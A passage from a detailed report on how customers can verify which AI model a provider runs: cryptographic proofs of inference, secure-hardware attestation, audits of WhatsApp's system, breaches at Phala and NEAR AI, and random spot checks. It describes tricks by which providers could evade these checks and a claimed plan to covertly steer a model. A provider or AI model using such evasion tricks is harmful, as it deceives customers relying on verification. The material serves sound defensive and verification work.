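The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. 孙 explains that each proof in the main test checked only one output token, the one immediately after the prompt, and confirmed that the committed model gave it the highest score. A batch of 24 proofs therefore verified 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

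FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, because a model can process a finished reply all at once instead of one token at a time. Anthropic's researchers tested this and found no measurable increase in proving time. FlashProve checked 39.1 reply tokens a second, which implies that replies filled about a third of each window. But according to Solberg, this mode applies a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. A provider could therefore swap in some tokens that the model would not have ranked first.

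The looser standard matters because most services pick tokens partly at random, and FlashProve does not check how the provider made those random choices. It also cannot detect when the provider cuts a reply short, because the first part still passes as a shorter reply.

Sable shows that a proof can cover these points. It derives the random choices from a number that the customer supplies, so the provider cannot keep drawing until it gets an answer it likes. Its proofs also cover the rule for when to stop. But Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model, so he recommends Sable for open models.

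FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most professional work. The clinic firm's one-page summary alone would fill more than half of the window, leaving little room for the discharge notes. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens, but long texts take a lot of work because every token must be compared with all the earlier ones. At that length, the comparisons make up about half of the work.

A proof can show that a reply came from the weights with a particular fingerprint, but the customer also needs to know which model that fingerprint belongs to. If the model is open, the customer could download the weights and recompute a plain fingerprint such as Sable's. Nobody outside the company can do this for a closed model, so the customer has to trust the company's claim that the fingerprint belongs to the model on the price list. The proof is still useful if an independent evaluator has tested the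 model with that fingerprint.

Such a proof would also have exposed some of the covert changes Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5. Adding a steering vector changes the calculation, so the provider could no longer prove that the committed weights alone produced the affected tokens. Verification would also fail if the provider altered the prompt, because the customer checks the proof against the prompt it sent. A company with a secret system prompt would therefore have to commit to that prompt too, as Song proposes.

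Finally, the delay means a proof can expose tampering but not prevent it. With batches of 24, the customer waits about four minutes for evidence about an answer it has already read. If an attacker has inserted malicious code and the customer runs it immediately, the customer will learn of the tampering only afterwards.

### What the Lean proofs establish

A customer who relies on FlashProve has to trust that its mathematics is right and that its software follows the mathematics. Anthropic's Claude helped build the system, and Constantin reports that its design choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a computer checks every step.

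The Lean proofs establish that, under the protocol, an honest provider's proof passes, a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. FlashProve comes with two programs for checking proofs. One is written in Lean, and the team has proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It runs slowly, so customers would normally use the other, which is written in C++ and is faster. The two programs gave the same result on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will.

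A malicious provider would look for a proof on which they disagree, and this is a realistic worry. Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about how efficiently a quantum computer could break certain codes. The security company Trail of Bits found flaws in the proof software and used them to forge a proof of an even better result. A customer with a lot at stake could avoid this danger by running FlashProve's slower Lean program.

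The prover has no formal guarantee. This does not help a provider cheat, because soundness depends only on the program that checks the proof. But it does put the provider's secret weights at risk, because they are protected only if the prover hides them as the protocol requires. A bug in the prover could leak information while every proof still passed.

A proof can also prove the wrong thing. FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that all three agree. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they mean what the paper claims, and the team has published an interactive viewer to help. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run some tests before relying on Lean code written by AI, and says that nobody has done so systematically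 for many recent results.

Even so, relying on people to check the proofs would be worse. The cryptography company Succinct designed a way to add zero-knowledge to proof systems of this type, and the method's guarantees depended on about 30 pages of delicate argument. Succinct explains in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that it was not comfortable releasing so much unreviewed mathematics, so it had the argument formally checked. A reviewer of FlashProve has to read the theorem statements but can leave the long proofs to the computer.

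### The model that runs and the model in the proof

Proofs like FlashProve's require exact whole numbers, but AI chips normally use *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The result can depend on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

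A chip may change the order of its additions depending on how many other customers' requests it is handling. This usually changes the token scores only slightly, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight change can alter which one is chosen, and then all the following text may change as well. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services give varying answers to the same prompt even when set to always choose the most probable token.

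FlashProve and Sable avoid this by converting the model to use only integer arithmetic, which has exactly one correct result. The converted model differs slightly from the original. For FlashProve, Solberg reports that the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

This leaves the provider with two options. The first is to serve the integer model. The proof then covers exactly what the customer received, but the customer gets a somewhat altered model. Solberg took this approach and measured the loss. With Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The effect on actual tasks was smaller. For two newer Qwen models, scores stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original on a general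 knowledge test and within 1.7 on school mathematics problems.

The provider can instead keep serving the floating-point model and prove the computation of the integer one. But the two models sometimes choose different tokens, so an honest provider will sometimes fail the check. If the models had an independent 6.8% chance of disagreeing at each token, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match. Disagreements are probably rarer in text that the model wrote itself, but requiring whole replies to match would still often fail honest providers. A looser standard solves that problem but makes cheating easier.

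Song also points out that each failed proof leaks a little information about hidden numbers inside the model, because whether a proof succeeds depends on those numbers. Even if the proof failed for only one honest reply in a million, an attacker who sent a million requests could learn something the proof was supposed to hide.

### Proving floating-point arithmetic directly

FlashProve-Next, published by Song in November 2026, aims to prove the computation the provider's chips actually performed. Song is an independent researcher and, despite the paper's name, not part of Anthropic's team.

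The provider runs its normal software, which records the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. After the reply is finished, the provider commits to the record, and a hash of the commitment selects some blocks at random. For each selected block, the proof takes the recorded inputs, works out the correct output v and compares it with the output v̂ that the chip produced. For most blocks, every number in the output has to satisfy

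|v̂ᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ rᵢ

where rᵢ is the largest error that honest rounding could cause. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, storing a number can change it by up to about one part in 256. Each check starts from the chip's own recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up from one layer to the next. This is also why the proof needs no separate integer copy of the whole model.

The guarantee is statistical. At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch the usual ways of saving money. Sending a request to a cheaper model, for example, makes nearly every block wrong.

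If half of the blocks are wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss them is (1/2)ᵏ. For a single attempt, forty checks reduce that chance to about one in a trillion. But a cheating provider can change irrelevant data in the record to get a new random selection, and can keep trying in private. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of a service, which raises the requirement to 105 checks. The system makes 105 checks each on the processing of the prompt, the computation behind the reply, and the choice of tokens. Without this separation, a provider could process a very long prompt honestly and then use a cheaper model for a short reply, which might account for only 5% of the total work.

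| Share of bad computation or tokens that the provider can get away with | Checks per reply | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% (default) | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Measurements revealed a loophole in an earlier version of the method. A provider could skip half of the model's layers and record zeros as the inputs to the missing blocks. Those blocks passed because any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero. The provider saved 38% of the computation, but the method counted only about 0.01% of it as bad. Song fixed this by also counting a block as bad if certain blocks that feed into it are bad.

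In a related trick that still works, the provider processes the prompt properly in the first few layers and replaces it with zeros in the rest. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt, with only about 4% of the computation counted as bad. Song excludes the trick from the guarantee because nobody would use it except to fool this particular proof, and its effect on the quality of the answers is unknown. That is a weak reason if providers have a large financial incentive to cheat.

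The prototype is also far from the scale of FlashProve. Song's main result, a proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3-0.6B, took 450 seconds of chip time for a file of about 8 MB. It used 153 checks instead of 315. The lower number is enough only if an outside source supplies the random selection, so that the provider has fewer chances to retry. Song ran the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B with only a handful of checks, and proved a narrower statement for a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in 1.49 seconds. The 30-billion-parameter test left the sampled weights public. The mathematical argument that the prototype's newest version hides a provider's secrets is also incomplete.

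In tests on five models, Song checked 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and 1.96 million rows of other operations, and the tolerance did not reject any honest results. This depends on each chip's rounding error staying within its stated limit, and Song found one configuration where it did not. Such a fault would make honest proofs fail but would not let dishonest ones pass.

### The cost of proving every request

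Proving every request still takes too much computation for routine use. With FlashProve, proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as much chip time as a standard serving program needed to read them, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The comparison covers only reading a finished text, which a chip can do in parallel. Writing a reply one token at a time takes more chip time per token, so the multiple for a complete service would probably be lower.

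| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model measured | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, 17 billion active) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Arithmetic proved | Integer version | Integer version | Floating point, within a tolerance |
| Reply tokens checked | One, or all by a looser standard | All, including the random choices | A random sample |
| Chip time per proof | 58 seconds, or 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds |
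| Proof size | 18.78 MB | About 141 MB | About 8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but not fully proved |

A single proof costs little. Solberg calculates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public chip rental prices. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a FlashProve proof of 1,024 tokens costs about 0.8 cents. At Solberg's price, the clinic firm could have 10,000 summaries proved for $640, which may be reasonable for medical records. But a provider that proved all its traffic would need dozens of proving chips for every chip that reads prompts.

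The computation needed for these proofs may fall quickly. At the workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign discussed how researchers had narrowed the gap over the previous two years. FAR.AI's account concludes that proving the answers of leading models in real time is increasingly plausible in the coming years. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) and *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describe other proof systems for language models. The start-up Attestable has raised $20 million and says it has made such proofs practical. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable's system handles up to 16,000 tokens but also relies on integer arithmetic for matrix products.

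For now, proving only selected requests makes more sense. A provider could generate proofs when a customer asks, or for a random sample of its traffic. Anthropic, as reported by 孙, suggests that a software company could also prove that a particular model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of code and found none. At 110 tokens a second, such a proof would take one H100 about two and a half hours. But with the current limit of 1,024 tokens, the model would have to examine the code in very small pieces.

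## Can secure hardware show what a provider's servers are doing?

Secure hardware can show a customer which software will receive a prompt, and it slows a model down far less than a mathematical proof does. But it cannot show that the software handles the prompt properly. In November 2026, Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that sell inference inside secure hardware, disclosed that attackers could have read customers' requests. In both cases the chips worked as designed, and the weaknesses were in the software and how the companies had set it up.

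A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect the clinic firm's discharge notes, which the provider can still read when it uses a proof of inference. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it is not yet mature enough for AI models. The model therefore needs the notes in readable form. *Private inference* decrypts the prompt inside a TEE, where the people who run the server are not supposed to be able to read it.

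### From source code to encrypted prompt

The provider first compiles its server software from source code and hashes the result. It then publishes this hash, called a *measurement*, ideally with the source code so that outsiders can see what software the hash identifies.

The server then starts in a protected mode. Recent Intel and AMD processors can run a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) in memory that the processor encrypts. The server's main operating system cannot read that memory, and neither can the software that manages the virtual machines. The processor also switches off the debugging tools that would otherwise let an operator watch the program at work. As each piece of software loads, the hardware adds it to the measurement, typically in a chain:

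new measurement = H(old measurement, H(next piece of software))

H is a hash function, so changing a single character of the first piece changes every later value in the chain. But a file that loads after the last measurement doesn't affect the chain, a gap that auditors later found in WhatsApp's system.

A separate graphics chip (GPU) does most of the work, so it needs protection too. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to use such a chip. In the first, the GPU holds the only key to the customer's data, and the processor passes along text it cannot read. In the second, the processor's TEE decrypts the prompt, does its part of the work and encrypts the data again for the GPU. This requires a TEE on both chips, so the customer needs evidence about both.

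Before sending a prompt, the customer's device sends the server a random number. The hardware returns an attestation, a report signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The report contains the random number, the measurement and a public key belonging to the TEE. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the TEE can decrypt it.

The customer's device checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, which rules out a fake chip, and that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out an old report. It also compares the measurement with the published fingerprint. If any check fails, the device sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts the prompt with the public key from the report. The prompt would then pass through the clinic firm's router as scrambled text, which is also all the provider's staff would see. The approved program decrypts the notes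 inside the TEE, runs the model and encrypts the summary for the clinic firm.

The same arrangement can provide evidence of which model answered, but only if the approved program is written to do so. When the weights arrive as separate files, for example, the program has to check their fingerprint before using them. In principle, it could also fix the settings and the system prompt, and count the hidden reasoning tokens for the bill. One attestation could therefore support every guarantee the clinic firm wants, if the program enforces them all.

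### Apple's public log

Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Apple lists the measurement of every production build in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Before sending a request, the phone obtains attestations from a group of servers and checks that their measurements appear in the log. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, then sends it through another company's relay to hide the phone's internet address from Apple. Apple says that the servers delete the request after answering it and that its staff cannot log in to them remotely.

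The log prevents a provider from giving one customer altered software without leaving a public record, which a published fingerprint alone cannot do. If a court ordered a provider to record one clinic's prompts, the provider could build an altered version of its software and show that clinic the altered fingerprint, while showing every other customer the normal one. With a public log, the clinic's device would refuse the altered version unless the provider had listed it publicly. Outsiders might take a while to notice the entry, but the provider couldn't remove it.

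Apple also publishes the software itself and a virtual research environment where anyone can run it and test the company's claims. But Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the servers, so a customer who distrusts Apple still has to rely on it heavily.

Meta divides these roles more widely in Private Processing, its system for AI features in WhatsApp. NCC Group (2025), one of two security firms that Meta hired to review the system, reports that one internet company, Cloudflare, keeps the public log and another, Fastly, relays the requests. The log includes hashes of both the software and the language model's prompts. These prompts are presumably Meta's standing instructions to the model, not users' messages. If so, Meta cannot change its hidden instructions without leaving a record.

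### A small cost in speed

A TEE runs the ordinary model at close to its ordinary speed. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on credentials that AI models issue from inside TEEs, reports that many language-model workloads slow down only minimally, and that most of the extra time goes on moving data between the processor and the GPU. That makes sense because the server moves the weights to the GPU when it loads the model, not with every request. A page of discharge notes then adds only a few kilobytes.

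According to Song, FlashProve needs about 71 to 93 times as much chip time to prove a text as a standard server needs to read it. Even if a TEE added 10% to the chip time of each request, its overhead would be less than 1/700 of the proof's. A TEE doesn't need an integer version of the model, so the customer gets the same model that an ordinary server would run. The customer also gets the evidence before sending the prompt, rather than minutes after reading the answer.

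The low overhead depends on having a GPU with a protected mode. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside TEEs and describes a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which work without a GPU. The researchers expected other platforms to have lower overhead, and to handle larger models by using protected GPUs such as the H100. Song notes that this kind of attestation does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which compete with Nvidia's AI chips.

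Few customers of the largest providers can use private inference yet. Ansari found that, as of September 2026, Google and Amazon rented out secure virtual machines but did not offer TEE protection through their main services for running AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such option either. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions, not to missing technology. This may be changing, since OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

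### Whom the customer still has to trust

Anyone who obtained a chip maker's signing keys could forge attestations for software that never ran, so the customer relies on the manufacturer to protect those keys. The customer also relies on the firmware (the low-level code that controls the chip) and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the list of approved measurements has to be up to date. If a provider finds a dangerous bug and the customer's device still accepts the version that contains it, the check can succeed even though the software is unsafe.

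Researchers have also shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors, so the customer relies on whoever guards the building. Flashbots, a research group that works on blockchain infrastructure, considers this a minor problem for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the company has a contract it can enforce in court. That would probably satisfy the clinic firm. A contract offers much less protection when the server is in an unknown person's home, like the one in France whose owner Dragos caught taking passwords from prompts.

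Cloud companies can also act as intermediaries between the customer and the chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Microsoft's attestation service as a closed system whose signature customers have to trust because they cannot independently check the hardware's attestation. On this view, a cloud attestation is mainly the company's assurance that the TEE is running in its own guarded data centre.

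Customers also have to trust the approved program itself. A TEE keeps other people out of the program's memory, but the program can read everything it processes. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that an approved application could return the correct answer while copying the prompt into a log outside the TEE. The attestation would still be valid, because it identifies the program but doesn't show whether the program keeps the prompt private. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way of grading evidence about AI systems, also treats attestation as necessary for trustworthy evidence but not sufficient for a correct verdict.

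Somebody therefore has to read the program. The clinic firm probably has nobody who can review an AI server's code, so it depends on outside reviewers. The firm can use the fingerprint to confirm that the server is running the version they approved. If nobody has reviewed that version, a matching fingerprint gives the firm very little assurance.

### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

The best-documented review of private inference took place at WhatsApp. The app encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but a server that summarises a group chat has to process the messages in readable form. Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that nobody outside a conversation would be able to access it, "not even Meta or WhatsApp".

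Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch, which took 12 weeks. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight rated high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. The serious ones could have let an attacker bypass the system's privacy guarantees.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four of the audit's findings in detail. In all four, a user's phone could have accepted an attestation from an unsafe system.

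| What the auditors found | What could have followed | What Meta changed |
|---|---|---|
| Some configuration files loaded after the measurement | An insider at Meta could have added code without changing the fingerprint | The system now allows only safe settings |
| The measurement left out tables that describe the server's hardware | The host computer could have gained access to protected memory | Tampering with the tables now changes the measurement |
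| The system accepted the firmware's own claim about its security updates | A processor with known weaknesses could have passed as up to date | The phone now relies on a certificate signed by AMD and requires a minimum version |
| Attestations contained no fresh random number or time | An attacker who broke into one TEE could have reused its attestation indefinitely | Each attestation now belongs to one connection |

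Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and explained why in each case. NCC Group's separate review brought the total to 49, according to heise online's *Writing Help*, although some may be duplicates.

Trail of Bits blames these problems on how Meta built and deployed its system, not on TEEs as such, and thinks other companies are likely to repeat them. It also says that testing how the system responded to malicious inputs and misbehaving components would have revealed many of them. Meta corrected the worst mistakes before they could harm anyone, which could suggest that review works. But Meta, one of the world's largest software companies, had still made eight serious mistakes, and it had the money for two outside reviews and chose to look for problems.

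Later research points to a problem that extends beyond one company's code. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven methods of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. With all seven, a customer could check a genuine server and still send data to a malicious one. WhatsApp's system was among those affected, despite the earlier audits. A working group on such connections at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is now using formal verification.

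The audits can also become outdated. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), the technical guide to the system, is in its third version, dated October 2026, so an audit from August 2025 may not describe everything that runs today.

### Two break-ins in November 2026

Phala sells only private inference, and it offered its attestations as evidence that it kept its promise of zero data retention (ZDR). Attackers breached one of its servers. Andrew Miller, who reviews TEE systems as a volunteer, writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that the server was running in a development mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. The attackers also needed a weakness in Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

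Volunteers had already noticed similar problems. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that some of Phala's live traffic passed through software left in a development mode. In August 2026, Bednar tested the encrypted service of Venice, a reseller that sends prompts through a gateway operated by Phala (*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, 2026). Bednar confirmed that Venice's own systems handled only encrypted text and that the attestations for the first two machines on the route were valid. But the gateway was using a development version of its basic software and assembled part of its program from stored files each time it started. Its measurement therefore did not identify the exact code that would read the prompts.

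Phala lost most of its traffic within days. That traffic came from OpenRouter, which sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November and nothing after that date. Miller reports that Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after Dragos's study.

At NEAR AI, the failure was in the software inside the TEE. The company runs its models with SGLang, an open-source program, which had a flaw that let an outsider run code on the server. NEAR AI had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions. It relied on its own software to block outsiders' access to them, and that software also had a bug.

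NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have watched requests on one server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also used that server to reach other parts of the company's network and download the account details of about 100 users, along with the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents that were not running in a TEE. NEAR AI fixed the vulnerability on all its servers, replaced its passwords and keys, and informed the developers of SGLang. The company says it now examines its inference software as rigorously as the protected environment around it.

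A customer who studied Phala's attestations closely might have noticed the development mode, as Phillips and Bednar did in other parts of Phala's service. Checking the attestations would not have helped at NEAR AI, because the server was running the published program and the flaws were in that program.

Ordinary providers suffered breaches too, and an intruder or a curious employee has less to overcome on a server without a TEE, so these incidents do not show that private inference is more dangerous than ordinary inference. Kang also mentions a case without a break-in, in which the software company Notion disclosed that one of its AI suppliers, Fireworks AI, had kept data despite a contract that promised zero retention. A TEE running properly reviewed software could prevent that. But customers who send a provider their most sensitive data because of its TEE have more to lose if the TEE turns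 out to be switched off.

### Valid attestations, unverified answers

Kang's research group at the University of Illinois looked for such weaknesses more systematically. In "Attested Code, Unattested Behavior", the group audited six TEE-based systems for AI inference and found nine recurring classes of failure.

Several of these concern which model answered, not who could read the prompt. In some cases, a customer's check could succeed even though the server was using a model the customer hadn't approved. In others, nothing checked the generation settings. The clinic firm could then have received a valid attestation along with a summary from a cheaper model, or from the right model with the wrong settings.

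Some systems also provided no evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same piece of work. Each chip could supply genuine evidence, but without a link between them, a successful check did not establish that the protected GPU had processed the customer's prompt.

Kang describes what the checks would have let through and does not report any case of a provider cheating. The findings still weaken the common argument that TEEs offer nearly the same assurance as a mathematical proof with a tiny fraction of the overhead. FlashProve's proof covers the calculation itself, whereas an attestation covers a program, so a customer can learn about the calculation from an attestation only if the program checks everything that matters.

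### Letting outsiders inspect the software

Providers can make their software easier to review by using a *reproducible build*, which lets anyone who compiles the published source code get exactly the same file as the provider, and therefore the same fingerprint. Without one, reviewers can read the source code but have to trust that the server runs it. Exact reproduction is hard because compilers often add details such as the time or folder names. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds but had not fully achieved them.

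Public logs let reviewers work out later which software ran on a given day. NEAR AI publishes the code and settings for its confidential service, and teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's customers, has reviewed every version since July 2026. In August, teemoon noted that SGLang's administrative functions had no password. In September, it noted that only NEAR AI's own software blocked outside access to those functions. NEAR AI had still not set a password when the attack came, and teemoon later wrote that its audits had missed the two bugs the attacker used.

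Volunteers can also miss the same flaw repeatedly. In November a security researcher known as KTibow reported a flaw in Venice's encryption that could have let an insider at Venice, or anyone who had broken into its servers, read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had examined that code without spotting the flaw.

According to Miller, the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice has had only one professional audit. The company zkSecurity carried it out in 2025, and it covered dstack, a framework all three services depend on. Miller knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty (a reward for reporting security flaws) that covers this software. This is very little scrutiny compared with the two reviews Meta paid for, especially for services whose main selling point is privacy.

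Open review isn't possible when a provider wants to keep its code secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running the review inside a TEE. One TEE compiles the secret source code and certifies that this code produced the program with a certain measurement. Another runs automated tests on the same source code and certifies the results. A customer can combine the two certificates to confirm that the program on the server came from code that passed the tests, without seeing the code.

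Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a program that searches Python code for common security mistakes. Such tools find only the kinds of problem they are built to detect. The customer would also be trusting TEEs to certify software that runs in TEEs, so a fundamental weakness in the hardware could undermine the certificates and the service at once.

### Proving what the software cannot do

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program cannot behave in certain ways, whatever input it receives, so it can rule out bad behaviour that reviewers might overlook. In December 2026 Kang announced Confine, a project consisting of two systems that applies formal verification to the software inside a TEE.

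The first, Verity, is a new inference service that Kang's group designed for verification. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, the small model Song also used. The proofs show that each successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the response returns through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked.

Verity's proofs also cover how the service reuses private memory between requests, which rules out a subtle kind of leak. While a language model writes, it stores intermediate results in an area of memory called the key-value cache. If the service reuses that memory without properly separating requests, one patient's record could influence the answer to another customer. A test for ordinary memory errors would not catch the problem, because every memory access could still be valid.

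The second system, Bastion, proves something narrower about an existing program. Kang's group developed Bastion with the company Intrinsic Technologies for llama2.c, a compact program that runs Llama 2 models. The proof shows that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one designated private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the format of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but it doesn't establish that the answers are correct.

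A guarantee like Bastion's would address the type of failure NEAR AI suffered, because it covers malicious requests as well as ordinary ones. It would not have helped at Phala, where the server bypassed the TEE. The proofs and the hardware depend on each other, because the proof shows what a particular program can do and the attestation shows that the server is running that program.

Confine is still far from commercial use. Llama 4 Maverick, which FlashProve can handle, has more than 600 times as many parameters as Verity's model. Model size may not be the main obstacle, since Bastion's proof works for any weights in the right format. But commercial providers use much larger programs than llama2.c, spread the work over several GPUs, handle many customers' requests at once and change their software often. Each new version would need its own proof.

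AI may make such proofs affordable. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the security of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of computer-checked proof, and the researchers did not have to modify or simplify the code. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions, which state what the proofs establish and how the processor behaves. People still have to make sure those lines are right, as with FlashProve's Lean statements. If the specification for an AI service did not forbid one way of recording prompts, the software could pass every check and still record them.

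## Can checking a small sample of requests keep a provider honest?

A *spot check* verifies a random sample of requests, or of the steps within one request. A few hundred spot checks are very likely to catch a provider that swaps models on a large scale, however many requests it handles, but very unlikely to catch one that alters a few answers to a single customer.

### The economics of a random audit

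*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider cheats to save money. Sending a single request to a cheaper model saves very little, so a provider has to do it often to make cheating worthwhile. An auditor therefore needs to check only a small fraction of requests. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and, only after receiving each answer, asks the provider to prove that the promised model produced it.

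Suppose the provider cheats on a fraction f of requests, and an audit always exposes a cheated request. One random audit finds nothing with probability 1 − f, and n independent audits all find nothing with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching the provider at least once is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the provider cheats on 5% of requests, 60 audits have about a 95% chance of catching it, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. If it cheats on 1%, the auditor needs about 300 audits for the same chance. The total number of requests doesn't affect this calculation, so 300 audits work as well for a billion requests as for a hundred thousand.

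Some audits are less decisive. If an audit exposes a cheated request only with probability d, then f in the formula becomes f × d, and the auditor needs many more audits:

| Share of requests the provider cheats on | Audits for a 95% chance, if each exposes every cheated request | Audits for a 95% chance, if each exposes 1% of cheated requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 6,000 |
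| 1% | 299 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 |

Audits deter cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the savings. Suppose a provider handles a million requests a month and saves one cent each time it uses a cheaper model. Cheating on 5% of requests saves it $500 a month. With 60 conclusive audits a month, a penalty of about $525 makes this unprofitable on average. Cheating on every request saves $10,000, and the audits are certain to catch it, so the penalty must exceed $10,000.

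A penalty of that size also deters all lower rates of cheating. If the provider cheats half as often, it saves half as much, but its chance of getting caught falls by less than half. If auditing a cheated request had only a 1% chance of exposing the cheating, 60 audits would have a 45% chance of catching a provider that cheated on every request, and the penalty would have to exceed $22,000. Losing a few large customers could easily cost more than that.

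### What the audits would cost

Full proofs like FlashProve's take 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model. Proving just one request in 100 would therefore add 70% to 95% to the provider's computing costs, which is still too much for routine use. To keep the extra cost below 1%, the provider could prove no more than about one request in 9,500.

Large providers can easily stay below that rate because the number of audits does not grow with traffic. For a provider with a million requests a month, 300 full proofs would add 2% to 3% to its computing costs. For one with a billion, the added cost would be negligible. A customer that wants assurance about its own requests has to check a larger share of them, but at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, the clinic firm could have 300 of its 10,000 summaries proved for about $19.

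Guo and colleagues' method doesn't require converting the model to integers, as most full proofs do. Each time the model chooses a token, the provider records the scores used to make the choice. In an audit, a trusted program reruns the promised model at full precision, makes it choose the same tokens, and compares its probabilities with the provider's at each token. The distance between the two sets is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other.

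With Llama 3 70B, this distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens when the provider ran the model honestly in a 16-bit format, 1.7% when it compressed the model to 8 bits, and 11% when it used the much smaller 8B version. A single answer may contain few such tokens, so auditing one answer detected compression only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time across four models. For the two models that the researchers replaced with smaller ones, it detected the substitution 42% to 99% of the time.

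The researchers estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 honest requests would trigger a false alarm, extrapolating from a few thousand honest requests, none of which failed. At that rate, 3,000 audits a day could still produce a false alarm about once a month, so the auditor accepts up to three flagged requests a day. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit of a cheated request has a 1% chance of exposing it, the provider would exceed this limit on at least 30% of days. Its chance of staying within the limit for a month would be less than one in 40,000.

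Recording the scores slowed the provider's service by 1% or less. The audit itself took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference, which matters little if the auditor checks fewer than one request in 100,000. The prototype runs its audits inside an Intel TEE, although Guo and colleagues describe their method as working "without trusted hardware". The AI chips that serve customers do not need a TEE, but the auditor still has to trust Intel. Replacing the TEE with a cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust Intel, but each audit would take more computation.

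### Commit first, choose afterwards

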